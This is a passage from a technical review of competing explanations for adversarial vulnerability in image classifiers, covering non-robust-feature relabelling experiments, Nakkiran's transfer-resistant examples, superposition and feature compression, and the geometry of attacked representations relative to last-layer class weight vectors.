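2. Choose a wrong target class t for each training image, either at random from all the classes (which sometimes picks the true one) or by a fixed rule, such as "always the next class on the list".
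3. Run a targeted PGD attack of 100 steps until the network classifies the image as t. The whole perturbation can have a length of at most 0.5, which is about 2 levels out of 255 per pixel value if spread evenly.
4. Label the attacked image t. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and test it on clean test images with their correct labels.

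Under the fixed rule, for example, every attacked cat still looks like a cat but is labeled "deer". A network that learned from visible shapes would label clean cats as deer and misclassify nearly every clean image. With random targets, visible shapes would be almost useless for predicting the labels.

The new networks did far better than the 10% expected from guessing. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found a similar result with random targets but a weaker one with fixed targets.

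| Training images | Random targets | Fixed targets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-10, attacks made on an adversarially trained network | 25.2% | 5.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 87.9% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet sorts 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups. Its figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the classes are dogs, so a network biased towards dogs could score well unless the test set was balanced. The CIFAR-10 result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, where accuracy was 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones.

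The third row is a control. An adversarially trained network should rely little on non-robust features, so attacks on it should add few of them to the images. With fixed targets, the network trained on these images learned the visible shapes instead, so it gave the shifted label to 65.5% of clean test images. The network trained on images from attacks against the standard ResNet-50 did so for only 16.2%.

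Random targets can still leave robust features weakly correlated with the new labels, an effect Goh (2019) measured in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the labels, but an attack towards "cat" might then raise it by 0.1 and an attack towards "dog" lower it by 0.1, creating a faint correlation that a new network can learn. A linear classifier that Goh trained on ten provably robust features from the random-target set reached 23.5% on clean images, so robust features can explain part of the 63.3%. With the fixed-target set it reached 6.8%, which is below chance. The fixed-target result is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, even though its accuracy is lower.

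The experiment also works outside everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran it with random targets on five sets of medical images. New networks reached 59.2% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. The brittle features also hurt accuracy on corrupted images. On tissue slides altered by noise, blur and similar corruptions, a network with standard training scored 24.9% and an adversarially trained one 45.8%. On clean slides the standard network did better, with 88.6% against 76.1%. Because the targets were random, Goh's loophole remains open here too.

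### Why perturbations can teach a network anything

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the experiment should work in a simple case. They took two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a network with one hidden layer, trained for a very long time on images that are nearly perpendicular to one another as vectors. Such a network classifies a new image z by the sign of

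F(z) = Σ λ_n y_n (x_n · z), summed over the training images x_n

where every λ_n is positive. This is a linear classifier, and its weight vector is a weighted sum of training images. The best perturbation towards label t follows that vector:

η = ε t · Σ λ_n y_n x_n, divided by the length of the sum

An attack towards the positive class adds a faint blend of all the positive training images and subtracts a blend of the negative ones. The resulting perturbation looks like noise because so many images overlap.

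A second network trained on the relabelled images classifies by the sign of the sum of two terms. The first term comes from the mislabelled images themselves, and the second is a positive multiple of F. When the targets are random, the contributions to the first term largely cancel. For a test image weakly related to all N training images, each with d pixel values, the first term is at most of order d/N and the second of order d/√N. With enough images, the second term dominates and the second network agrees with the first network.

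In this model, the explanations from weights and from features are the same, because the perturbation follows the weight vector and the weight vector consists of training images. However, the proof does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, and it requires nearly perpendicular images and a limited perturbation. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same three researchers, covers any data distribution but assumes very wide two-layer networks. Neither proof covers a deep network such as ResNet-50.

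### Removing the brittle features from the data

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, standard training on data without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues built such a "robustified" dataset with the help of an adversarially trained network. For each training image x, they started from another training image, chosen without regard to its label, and changed its pixels until its representation matched that of x:

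minimise over x_r the length of φ(x_r) − φ(x)

The resulting image x_r was given the label of x. Because the starting image was unrelated to that label, only the features the adversarially trained network used should predict the label. The control was a second dataset, built in the same way from a network with standard training.

They then trained new networks on both datasets without attacks. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with attack limits measured as the length of the whole perturbation.

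| Training | Clean | Attack limit 0.25 | Attack limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original data | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robustified data | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control data | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the data must be partly responsible for the vulnerability. But adversarial training did much better, and the gap was wider in later tests. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0% accuracy for a network trained on robustified data and 61.6% for an adversarially trained one.

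Crawford and colleagues also looked for the reason by matching representations again, this time using the network trained on robustified data. As with a standard network, the resulting images still looked like their starting images and not like their labels. Standard training had apparently found brittle features in the robustified images too. The features a network learns thus depend on how it is trained as well as on the dataset, which weakens any claim that the vulnerability lies in the data alone.

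### What the view predicts for the last layer

If a perturbation adds real evidence for class t, φ should respond to it roughly as it responds to the same evidence in a photograph of t. The representation should move towards the class mean of t and so, in a collapsed network, towards w_t. This is an inference from the view, since Ilyas and colleagues did not measure last-layer angles.

The weights view predicts only the direction in which h moves, w_t − w_y, whereas the feature view predicts a destination. How close h gets to it depends on how much of the evidence the attack reverses, because the robust features still point to y. Suppose h in a collapsed ten-class network is a mixture of the two class means. With equal shares, h is on the boundary, 48.2 degrees from w_t. With 70% from class t and 30% from class y, the angle is 24 degrees. An angle near zero would mean either that non-robust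 features supply nearly all the evidence the last layer uses, or that the attack pushes them far enough past their normal values to outweigh the rest.

The control dataset gives some indirect support. Optimisation had moved its images' representations towards those of other images, often from other classes, but the images still looked like the ones they started from. Networks trained on them with the other images' labels classified 87.7% of clean test images correctly. Under φ, h can therefore move towards another class without a matching change in the picture, much as Zou and colleagues conjectured. However, the optimisation targeted a chosen representation, whereas an ordinary attack targets only the label.

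### Adversarial examples that carry no useful signal

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can also succeed without planting useful features. He attacked one ResNet18 with the help of ten others, trained from different random starting weights. At each step, his attack lowered the attacked network's loss on the target class t and the other ten networks' average loss on the true class y:

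new x = Π( x − α · sign( ∇ₓ L(x, t) + average of the ten ∇ₓ L_i(x, y) ) )

A perturbation that added real evidence for t would tend to shift the predictions of all eleven networks toward t, so the second gradient steers the attack away from such evidence. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
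|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network into the same class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Relabelling experiment, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Relabelling experiment, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His examples fooled the attacked network almost as often, but they rarely transferred to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned only the visible shapes.

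He also built a dataset in which brittle features should play no part. Its images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. He then trained a ResNet18 until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A shift of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

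In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted both results. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so that fixing bugs will not remove the problem. They argued that Nakkiran's examples support their account of transfer, in which an attack on one network fools another when both have learned the same brittle features. Earlier, Ilyas and colleagues had trained five architectures on the fixed-target set made from a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this set. Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they almost never transfer and networks learn almost nothing from them.

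Engstrom and colleagues point out in their reply that, with fixed targets, their new network followed the non-robust features (43.7%) more than the visible shapes (16.2%). This part of the reply is less secure, because Nakkiran's figures for ordinary PGD show the opposite preference, with 23.7% for the non-robust features and 40.4% for the visible shapes. The preference therefore depends on the attack and the training.

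Nakkiran also called the definition itself vacuous, because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. For any robust feature, some other function agrees with it on all the data but changes sharply nearby, such as the same feature with a brittle, uninformative term added. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas allow this, but answer that their experiment rules it out as an explanation. An attack on such a feature would flip only the uninformative term, so with fixed targets the new network would learn the shifted labels from the robust part. The fixed-target result is therefore stronger evidence than the definition alone would suggest.

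Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the two kinds of example are using four extra networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. They measured how much a perturbation changed the four networks' average output, as a fraction of the usual difference in that output between clean images of the two classes. A value near 0 indicates a bug specific to the attacked network, and a value near 1 indicates that the perturbation affects the other networks about as much as a real change of class. At a perturbation limit of 3/255, 39.6% of successful targeted PGD examples scored below 0.1, compared with 0.2% at the usual limit of 8/255.

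By this measure, nearly all the PGD examples that the angular evidence rests on would count as feature-based. But the measure counts anything that five similar networks share as a feature of the data, including any flaw that comes from their common architecture. In a second test, which doesn't depend on the extra networks' outputs in the same way, Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to examples made with a limit of 16/255. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the examples made by Nakkiran's method went back to the true label.

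Both kinds of example must raise the logit of t above that of y, so we can't distinguish them by the wrong label, but we might be able to by comparing their angles to w_t. If Nakkiran's examples were as well aligned with w_t as ordinary ones, alignment would not be a sign of real evidence for t. Nakkiran reported success rates and accuracies but no angles.

### Do the features help under other kinds of training?

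In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that a real feature should help any reasonable learning method, as shapes and colours do. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by matching representations, and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training on labels, and the other three used images without labels: contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of the same image similar representations; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise. They then used a linear classifier on top of each network to measure how useful its representations were.

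Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on natural images and took the lowest of the four ratios. This was 0.79 for the robust version and 0.31 for the non-robust one. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between kinds of training. An attack on the contrastive loss lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas an attack on the usual cross-entropy loss lowered it to 0.8%.

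The disagreement is partly about what counts as a "real" feature. The 2019 definition requires only that a feature correlate with the label, and the shortcuts do. The comparison may also be biased against faint features. In the non-robust images, the visible content belongs to an unrelated starting image, and nothing in training without labels favours a faint pattern over the obvious one. Contrastive networks have brittle features of their own, and a dataset built from them gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning but 18.7% under training on labels. This suggests that natural images contain many faint patterns and that each training method picks up a different set. At the last layer, a perturbation might therefore move h towards class t in one network but hardly move it in another that was trained differently.

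*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes a less mysterious explanation, in which many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attack could then trigger the "whiskers" response without adding visible whiskers. If so, real and spurious evidence would be hard to separate, because both would produce the same internal response. This shifts attention from the patterns in the data to how a network stores them, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) looks for the cause there.

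## The view that the way a network packs and compresses features creates the weakness

A ResNet18 representation has 512 entries but may have to record far more than 512 features of an image, such as fur, whiskers, wheels and sky. If each feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, the layer could represent at most 512. Superposition avoids this limit by letting the directions overlap. The overlap usually does little harm, because any one image activates only a few features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggested that it nevertheless makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

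Suppose feature i has strength a_i and lies along a direction v_i of length 1, so that h is the sum of all the a_i v_i. Reading feature j along its own direction then gives

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over the other features i

The second term is interference, which stays small on an ordinary image because most of the a_i are zero. An attacker can increase it by changing many features slightly and choosing the sign of each change so that they all push v_j · h in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues had made the same argument about pixels.

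### Four classes in two dimensions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could control the overlap. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, many of them zero, and each number counts as evidence for one of k classes. The correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear encoder W_e compresses the input x into a representation h = W_e x in a narrow layer called the bottleneck, which has only m < k entries, and a linear decoder turns h into k logits. The trained networks labelled more than 95% of inputs correctly. After an attack, the experimenter can add up the evidence again to check that the correct label is unchanged, which is more exact than any check available for photographs.

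In a small example of the problem, four classes share two dimensions, and each class uses the same direction in the encoder and the decoder.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Evidence before | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Logit before | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| Evidence after | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Logit after | 0.44 | 0.46 | −0.44 | −0.46 |

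The attacker has changed each number by 0.03. A still has the most evidence, but the network now answers B. Because A and C lie on the same line, h contains only the evidence for A minus the evidence for C. Raising the evidence for C therefore lowers A's logit, even though that evidence is irrelevant to comparing A with B. If each class had its own dimension, the logits would equal the evidence and the answer would still be A.

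The network is linear, so the weights view's formula for a linear φ applies, with the encoder W_e in place of A. A perturbation δ changes the lead of a wrong class t over the true class y by δ · W_eᵀ(w_t − w_y). For a δ of fixed length, this is greatest when the two vectors are parallel:

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_y), so entry i of δ is proportional to v_i · (w_t − w_y)

Here v_i is column i of the encoder, the direction in which input i moves h. In the example, w_B − w_A is (−1, 1) and the four dot products are −1, 1, 1 and −1. Their signs match those of the changes in the table. Half of the attack's effect comes from C and D.

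The weights view and the superposition view are especially hard to separate here because training aligned each class's decoder row with its encoder direction, though the design didn't force it to. The class weights and feature directions are therefore nearly the same vectors (w_c ≈ v_c), and superposition adds only a reason why the vectors of different classes overlap.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with the perturbations that PGD found. The average cosine was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations gave 0.00. The high cosines are weak evidence for superposition, because the gradient in a linear network is always W_eᵀ times a blend of weight differences, whether or not the classes overlap. A cosine near 1 mainly shows that a single wrong class dominated the blend.

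### Adding and removing the overlap

Experiments that change the amount of superposition are more informative. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes. It learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They also added classes while keeping the bottleneck at two dimensions. With independent inputs and a perturbation limit of 0.1, accuracy under attack fell from 100% for two classes to 88.1% for four, 75.4% for six and 56.3% for eight. When they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between two other classes did not change that class's inputs. The formula predicts this, because v_i · (w_t − w_y) is zero for those inputs.

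The formula also implies that overlap creates the weakness only when it is uneven. If three classes are placed in two dimensions at 120 degrees to each other (a simplex), each logit is 1.5 times the evidence for its class minus half the total evidence. The total is the same for every class, so the class with the most evidence always wins. In any simplex, the weight vector of every class other than t and y is perpendicular to w_t − w_y, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the evidence for those classes.

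This limits what the toy result can explain about CIFAR-10. Ten class directions fit into a simplex in nine dimensions, and the last layer of a ResNet18 has 512. In a collapsed network, overlap between the class weight vectors therefore cannot cause the weakness, and any harmful superposition must involve other features inside φ. But on ImageNet, as Stevinson and colleagues point out, a ResNet18 has to fit 1,000 classes into the same 512 dimensions.

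In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features, which were not classes, into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features are rarely active, such a network stores more of them in the same space. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already reported that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis found the same rise using a different attack, which could change the input by 10% of its average length. Vulnerability dipped once during this rise, where features had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

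Changing how often features are active also changes the test data, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis therefore ran the experiment in reverse, keeping the data the same and training the networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The networks became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Many robust networks also resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

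### Why attacks might transfer

Superposition could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If one network's encoder and decoder vectors are a rotated copy of another's, both networks have the same best perturbation. A rotation Q turns W_eᵀ(w_t − w_y) into W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_y), which is the same vector because QᵀQ = I.

Independently trained networks do not always arrange the classes in the same way. When the inputs are uncorrelated, one order of the classes around a circle is about as good as another, so different networks can learn different orders. Correlations between the inputs make some orders better than others. Stevinson and colleagues found that 5% of attacks transferred between networks when the inputs were uncorrelated, 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 98% when the correlations linked all the classes.

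Image classifiers seem to arrange classes in a similar order because they make similar mistakes. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 tended to place easily confused classes, such as cat and dog, close together. Stevinson and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet images. It reached nearly 100% accuracy, its classes were about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between runs. A shared class order therefore cannot explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks this accurate.

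### Bottlenecks in image classifiers

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues put a bottleneck just before the last layer of image networks and trained the whole system together. They varied the bottleneck's width from a fifth of the number of classes up to the full number. The table shows results for their vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with PGD perturbations limited to 2/255. The last column shows how closely the attack follows the bottleneck's geometry, measured as the correlation between two profiles of the attack across the uninvolved classes, one based on the movement of h and the other on the perturbation in input space.

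| Bottleneck width | Clean images | Attacked images | Noisy or blurred images | Correlation of profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% | 0.16 |

The correlation rises as the bottleneck narrows, and the same pattern appeared in a ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer, which have quite different designs. In the ResNet-50, the average overlap between class vectors fell from 0.60 at width 2 to 0.12 at width 10. These values are close to those for evenly spaced vectors. Ten vectors spread evenly around a circle have an average absolute cosine of 0.61, and ten vectors in a simplex have 0.11.

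Stevinson and colleagues use the table to rule out another explanation, that a narrow bottleneck merely makes the network worse at everything. Accuracy on noisy or blurred images rises and falls with clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack barely changes. That small change is also a problem for the superposition explanation. Widening the bottleneck removed most of the overlap between classes but raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points. The widest network kept 15% of its correct answers under attack, compared with 20% for the narrowest. Overlap between classes shapes the attacks on these networks, but most of the vulnerability remains without it.

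The first version of the paper suggested the opposite. In it, the researchers trained a transformer, froze it, and fitted bottlenecks of different widths to it. With a limit of 0.01, the network kept 61.7% of its clean accuracy at width 2 and 81.8% at width 10. The two versions also used different networks and attacks, so the cause of the change is uncertain. Adding a bottleneck after training may introduce new weaknesses into an otherwise unchanged φ, while joint training may let φ become fragile at any width.

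The overlap that matters may then lie deeper in the network, where nobody knows the true features. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition there, so they compared ImageNet ResNet18s with different amounts of adversarial training. They examined each with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active entries in a large dictionary of features. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the robust networks' activity more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But simpler or less varied representations would also be easier to rebuild.

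In the final stage of the network, clean images activated 126 dictionary entries on average and PGD examples activated 351, which fits the idea that attacks work through many interfering features at once. However, images from the one-step fast gradient sign attack activated only 128. The autoencoders were also trained on normal activity, so some of the extra entries may reflect how poorly they describe unfamiliar inputs. The experiment shows that robustness affects a proxy for superposition, but not that reducing superposition in a real network would make it robust.

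### A vulnerable network without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues themselves describe a counterexample in the first version of their paper. They trained a network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. Each input number was a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its value. The network solved the task by converting the numbers into sines and cosines at a few frequencies. It stored these values along perpendicular directions, so there was no superposition, but small changes to the list for the first number still produced wrong answers.

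The successful perturbations were made of waves at the network's own frequencies. Each wave shifts a sine or cosine that later layers use. Stevinson and colleagues built an attack from such a wave by hand, without gradients. Changing the network's answer for 0 + 0 took a perturbation of length 0.22 with their wave, 0.17 with PGD, and 0.97 when only a single entry was changed. None of the attacks transferred to networks that had learned other frequencies. The example is somewhat artificial, because a list with fractional entries no longer represents a whole number and its "correct" label is a matter of convention. It still supports their conclusion that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

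### Compression and the loss of distance

Superposition concerns how many features share a layer. A related account, feature compression, starts from the idea that a network may use only a small part of the difference between two classes. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) analyzed a simple case in which a classifier multiplies an input of N numbers by a random matrix and decides from the resulting M numbers. Suppose an attacker wants input x to pass for a point c in another class. Most of the difference c − x lies in directions that the matrix discards, so the attacker needs to add only the part it keeps. The length of that part is about √(M/N) times the length of c − x, or 5.7% for a CIFAR-sized input compressed to ten numbers.

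Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, show that certain kinds of compressible structure in a network can create a small number of highly sensitive directions in the representation space, which attackers can exploit. This is one possible explanation for why φ stretches some tiny input changes so much, which the weights view leaves open.

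Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, compare networks with the best possible classifier for the same data. Their first theorem has d classes with one training point each, and every point is a list of d random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The network must output exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for every other class on each training point. With a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, two statements hold:

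1. Any two points are at least about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that chooses the nearest training point tolerates any perturbation shorter than about √(2d)/2.
2. For any given class, some perturbation of length at most C changes the network's answer, where C does not depend on d.

The theorem is about a network with a hidden layer, though the proof treats that network as linear. It describes the points in new coordinates. The first axis, q₁, runs along x₁. The second is perpendicular to it and lies in the plane of x₁ and x₂, and each further axis accommodates one more point. The coordinates of the points then form a triangular matrix R. With four points it looks like this:

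| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | R₁₁ | R₁₂ | R₁₃ | R₁₄ |
| q₂ | 0 | R₂₂ | R₂₃ | R₂₄ |
| q₃ | 0 | 0 | R₃₃ | R₃₄ |
| q₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | R₄₄ |

The output for class 4 has to be 0 at x₁, x₂ and x₃. These points span the first three axes, so a linear output can depend only on the fourth coordinate, and it must equal (q₄ · x)/R₄₄. With d points, the last point has length about √d because it has d coordinates of typical size 1, but the output for class d depends on only one of them, R_dd. An attacker who subtracts that coordinate reduces the output for class d from 1 to 0.

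The attacker can also raise the output for class d−1 to 1 by changing the second-last coordinate from R_(d−1,d) to R_(d−1,d−1). The squared length of the whole perturbation is

(R_(d−1,d−1) − R_(d−1,d))² + R_dd²

For random points this averages 4 for any d, so a typical perturbation has length about 2. With d = 3,072, the nearest-point classifier tolerates perturbations of length about 39. The order of the points is arbitrary, so the argument applies to every class.

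The gap in the theorem arises because there are enough training points to leave each class only one free direction. With half as many points as dimensions, the part of x_d perpendicular to all the others would have length about √(d/2), and a linear network could use all of it. Another theorem by Gao and colleagues covers 2^d points in two classes. Each point is a random matrix times a vector of +1s and −1s, and the vector's last entry determines the label. As before, the classes are a distance of order √d apart, but a perturbation of constant size fools a linear network that fits them perfectly.

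### Angles between gradients and differences in the data

For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues express the argument in terms of the angle θ between the gradient of the logit difference and the straight line from an input to the nearest point of another class. A step along that line changes the logit difference only |cos θ| times as much as an equal step along the gradient. If the gradient keeps roughly the same size, the attacker therefore needs only |cos θ| times the perturbation that the nearest-point classifier tolerates. This angle is measured in pixel space, unlike the angle between h and a weight vector.

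The prediction from the triangular matrix fit well on artificial data. For linear networks with 12 inputs, the average |cos θ| was 0.36, compared with a predicted 0.33. This average covers the 18 of the 50 trained networks that fitted all the data and whose weights pointed in the predicted direction. The next table compares the cosine with actual attacks on nonlinear networks. Gao and colleagues took the gradient at the attacked input for the artificial data and at the clean image for MNIST and ImageNet.

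| Data | Size of cos θ | Perturbation that fooled the network, as a share of half the distance to the other class |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 17 inputs | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| MNIST, 7 changed to 1 | 0.22 to 0.33 | 0.25 to 0.82 |
| ImageNet, springer spaniel changed to Afghan hound | 0.0004 to 0.0012 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

Gao and colleagues covered part of the upper stroke of five MNIST 7s until the network classified them as 1s, which gave each image a close counterpart in the other class. In four of the five cases, the attack needed at least twice the share that the cosine predicts. The attack took only one step, so it may have missed smaller perturbations. Following the gradient along the whole path between the two images improved the prediction, but for one image the predicted share was still 0.35, while the measured share was 0.82.

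On ImageNet, the gradient was almost exactly perpendicular to the difference between the two dog images. None of the 44 cosines that Gao and colleagues list along the whole path was larger than 0.02. The path calculation predicted that the attack would need between 3% and 8% of half the distance between the images, which is the right range. However, the four measured perturbations all had lengths between 5.80 and 5.87, so they may reflect the attack's step size more than the images.

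Nearest-point classification is a sensible ideal for random points but not for photographs, where most of the pixel difference between two dogs comes from pose, lighting and background. A good classifier should ignore these, so its gradient would also be nearly perpendicular to the difference between two photographs. A small cosine alone therefore would not show that a network is flawed.

### Is the compression in the network or in the data?

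Gao and colleagues reject explanations based only on the data. In their theorems, a nearest-point classifier is robust on the same points where the network is not, so they attribute the weakness to the part of the data that the network uses. They also cite a 2023 finding by Li, Wang and colleagues that networks trained on supposedly robust features still fail under stronger attacks. They argue that a non-robust feature may be part of a robust one. In the triangular matrix, the fragile coordinate R_dd is one part of the point x_d, and a robust classifier would use it along with all the other parts. Removing such features from the data would therefore discard useful information.

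The nearest-point classifier also tolerates larger random noise than worst-case perturbations, so the same argument counters explanations that blame this gap. The classifier withstands random noise of length up to order d but worst-case perturbations only up to order √d. For the network, these limits are of order √d and order 1.

The data are still part of the theorem's explanation, because once a linear network has to fit d points perfectly, the points alone determine the direction it uses. That direction also meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature, since it predicts the label and a small change to the input reverses the prediction. The two sides disagree mostly about whether to blame that direction or the network's failure to use other directions. In 2026 Gao and colleagues also published a short version titled *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of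 Adversarial Fragility*. "May be" fits the longer paper better than "is", given its limitations, mainly idealised data and simple networks.

Neither study measured how compression affects the last layer. In the random-matrix case, an attacker can give x exactly the same compressed representation as c by adding only the part of c − x that the matrix keeps. If φ compressed photographs in a similar way, a small perturbation could move h to a typical representation of the wrong class, where it would align with w_t as well as the representations of that class's ordinary images do. An attack that stopped at the boundary would move h only part of the way, leaving it between the two classes.

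## Whether perturbed inputs end up aligned with a wrong class's weight vector

An attack succeeds as soon as h crosses a boundary, so the final angle between h and w_t depends on how far the attack moves h past that boundary. For a collapsed ten-class network, we can calculate the possible angles without measurements. The calculations below assume that the weight vectors have length 1 and form a simplex, that there are no biases, and that h is measured from the average over all classes.

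### What a wrong label implies about the angle

The network predicts the class t whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with h. That angle is 0 when h points along w_t. If h lies within the nine dimensions that the weight vectors span, the ten cosines between h and the weight vectors add up to 0, and their squares add up to 10/9. Let m be the largest cosine. The sum of squares is then at most 90m², which it reaches when nine cosines equal m and the tenth equals −9m. So 90m² must be at least 10/9, which means that m is at least 1/9 and the angle between h and w_t is at most arccos(1/9), or about 83.6°.

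A misclassified representation h can therefore lie anywhere from 0 to 83.6 degrees from the predicted class's weight vector, w_t, so misclassification alone tells us very little about how closely the two align. The upper limit occurs when h points directly away from the true class's weight vector, w_y, and the other nine classes tie. Misclassification also means that h is at least 48.2 degrees from w_y.

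As a baseline, a random direction within the nine dimensions has an average cosine of 0.56 with the nearest weight vector, which corresponds to 56 degrees. Only about three in a million random directions fall within 11.4 degrees of one of the ten vectors.

### Which way the loss pushes

An untargeted attack pushes h along the sum of p_c (w_c − w_y) over the wrong classes. At a fully collapsed point, h sits on the class mean of y, and all nine wrong classes have the same probability p. Their weight vectors add up to −w_y, because all ten add up to zero. Therefore

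∇ₕ L = p(−w_y − 9w_y) = −10p w_y

The push is directly away from w_y and favours no wrong class, so it leads towards the nine-way tie.

This balance is unstable, because any wrong class t that scores higher than the other wrong classes gets a larger share of the push. The table shows how quickly the push then turns towards w_t − w_y.

| Lead of t's logit over the other wrong classes | t's share of the wrong-class probability | Angle between the push and w_t |
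|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 83.6° |
| 1 | 25% | 75.5° |
| 3 | 72% | 52.3° |
| 5 | 95% | 43.5° |
| Very large | 100% | 41.8° |

In a perfect simplex, the geometry of the last layer makes no pair of classes more prone to confusion than any other, as Papyan and colleagues point out. So to the extent that a network has collapsed to a simplex, φ determines which wrong class an attacked input is assigned to. Mei and colleagues found that about a third of attacked aeroplanes were classified as birds, whereas an even split among the nine wrong classes would give a ninth. Either their networks were some way from a simplex, or φ responds more readily to pixel changes that lead from aeroplane to bird.

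PGD also does not stop at the boundary. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so steps are as large after the label changes as before. A pixel value can reach its limit in four steps, and a ten-step attack uses the remaining steps to raise the loss further. An attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the label, such as DeepFool, would leave h close to the boundary. The final angle therefore depends on both the attack and the network.

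### The path from one class mean to another

The simplest route is a straight line from the class mean of y through the class mean of t:

h = (1 − r) w_y + r w_t

Here r is the distance travelled as a fraction of the distance between the two means.

| r | Angle to w_t | Angle to w_y | Length of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4° | 0° | 1 |
| 0.5 (boundary) | 48.2° | 48.2° | 0.67 |
| 0.835 | 11.4° | 85.0° | 0.83 |
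| 1 | 0° | 96.4° | 1 |
| 1.26 | 11.3° | 107.7° | 1.31 |
| 2 | 25.2° | 121.6° | 2.33 |
| Very large | 41.8° | 138.2° | Very large |

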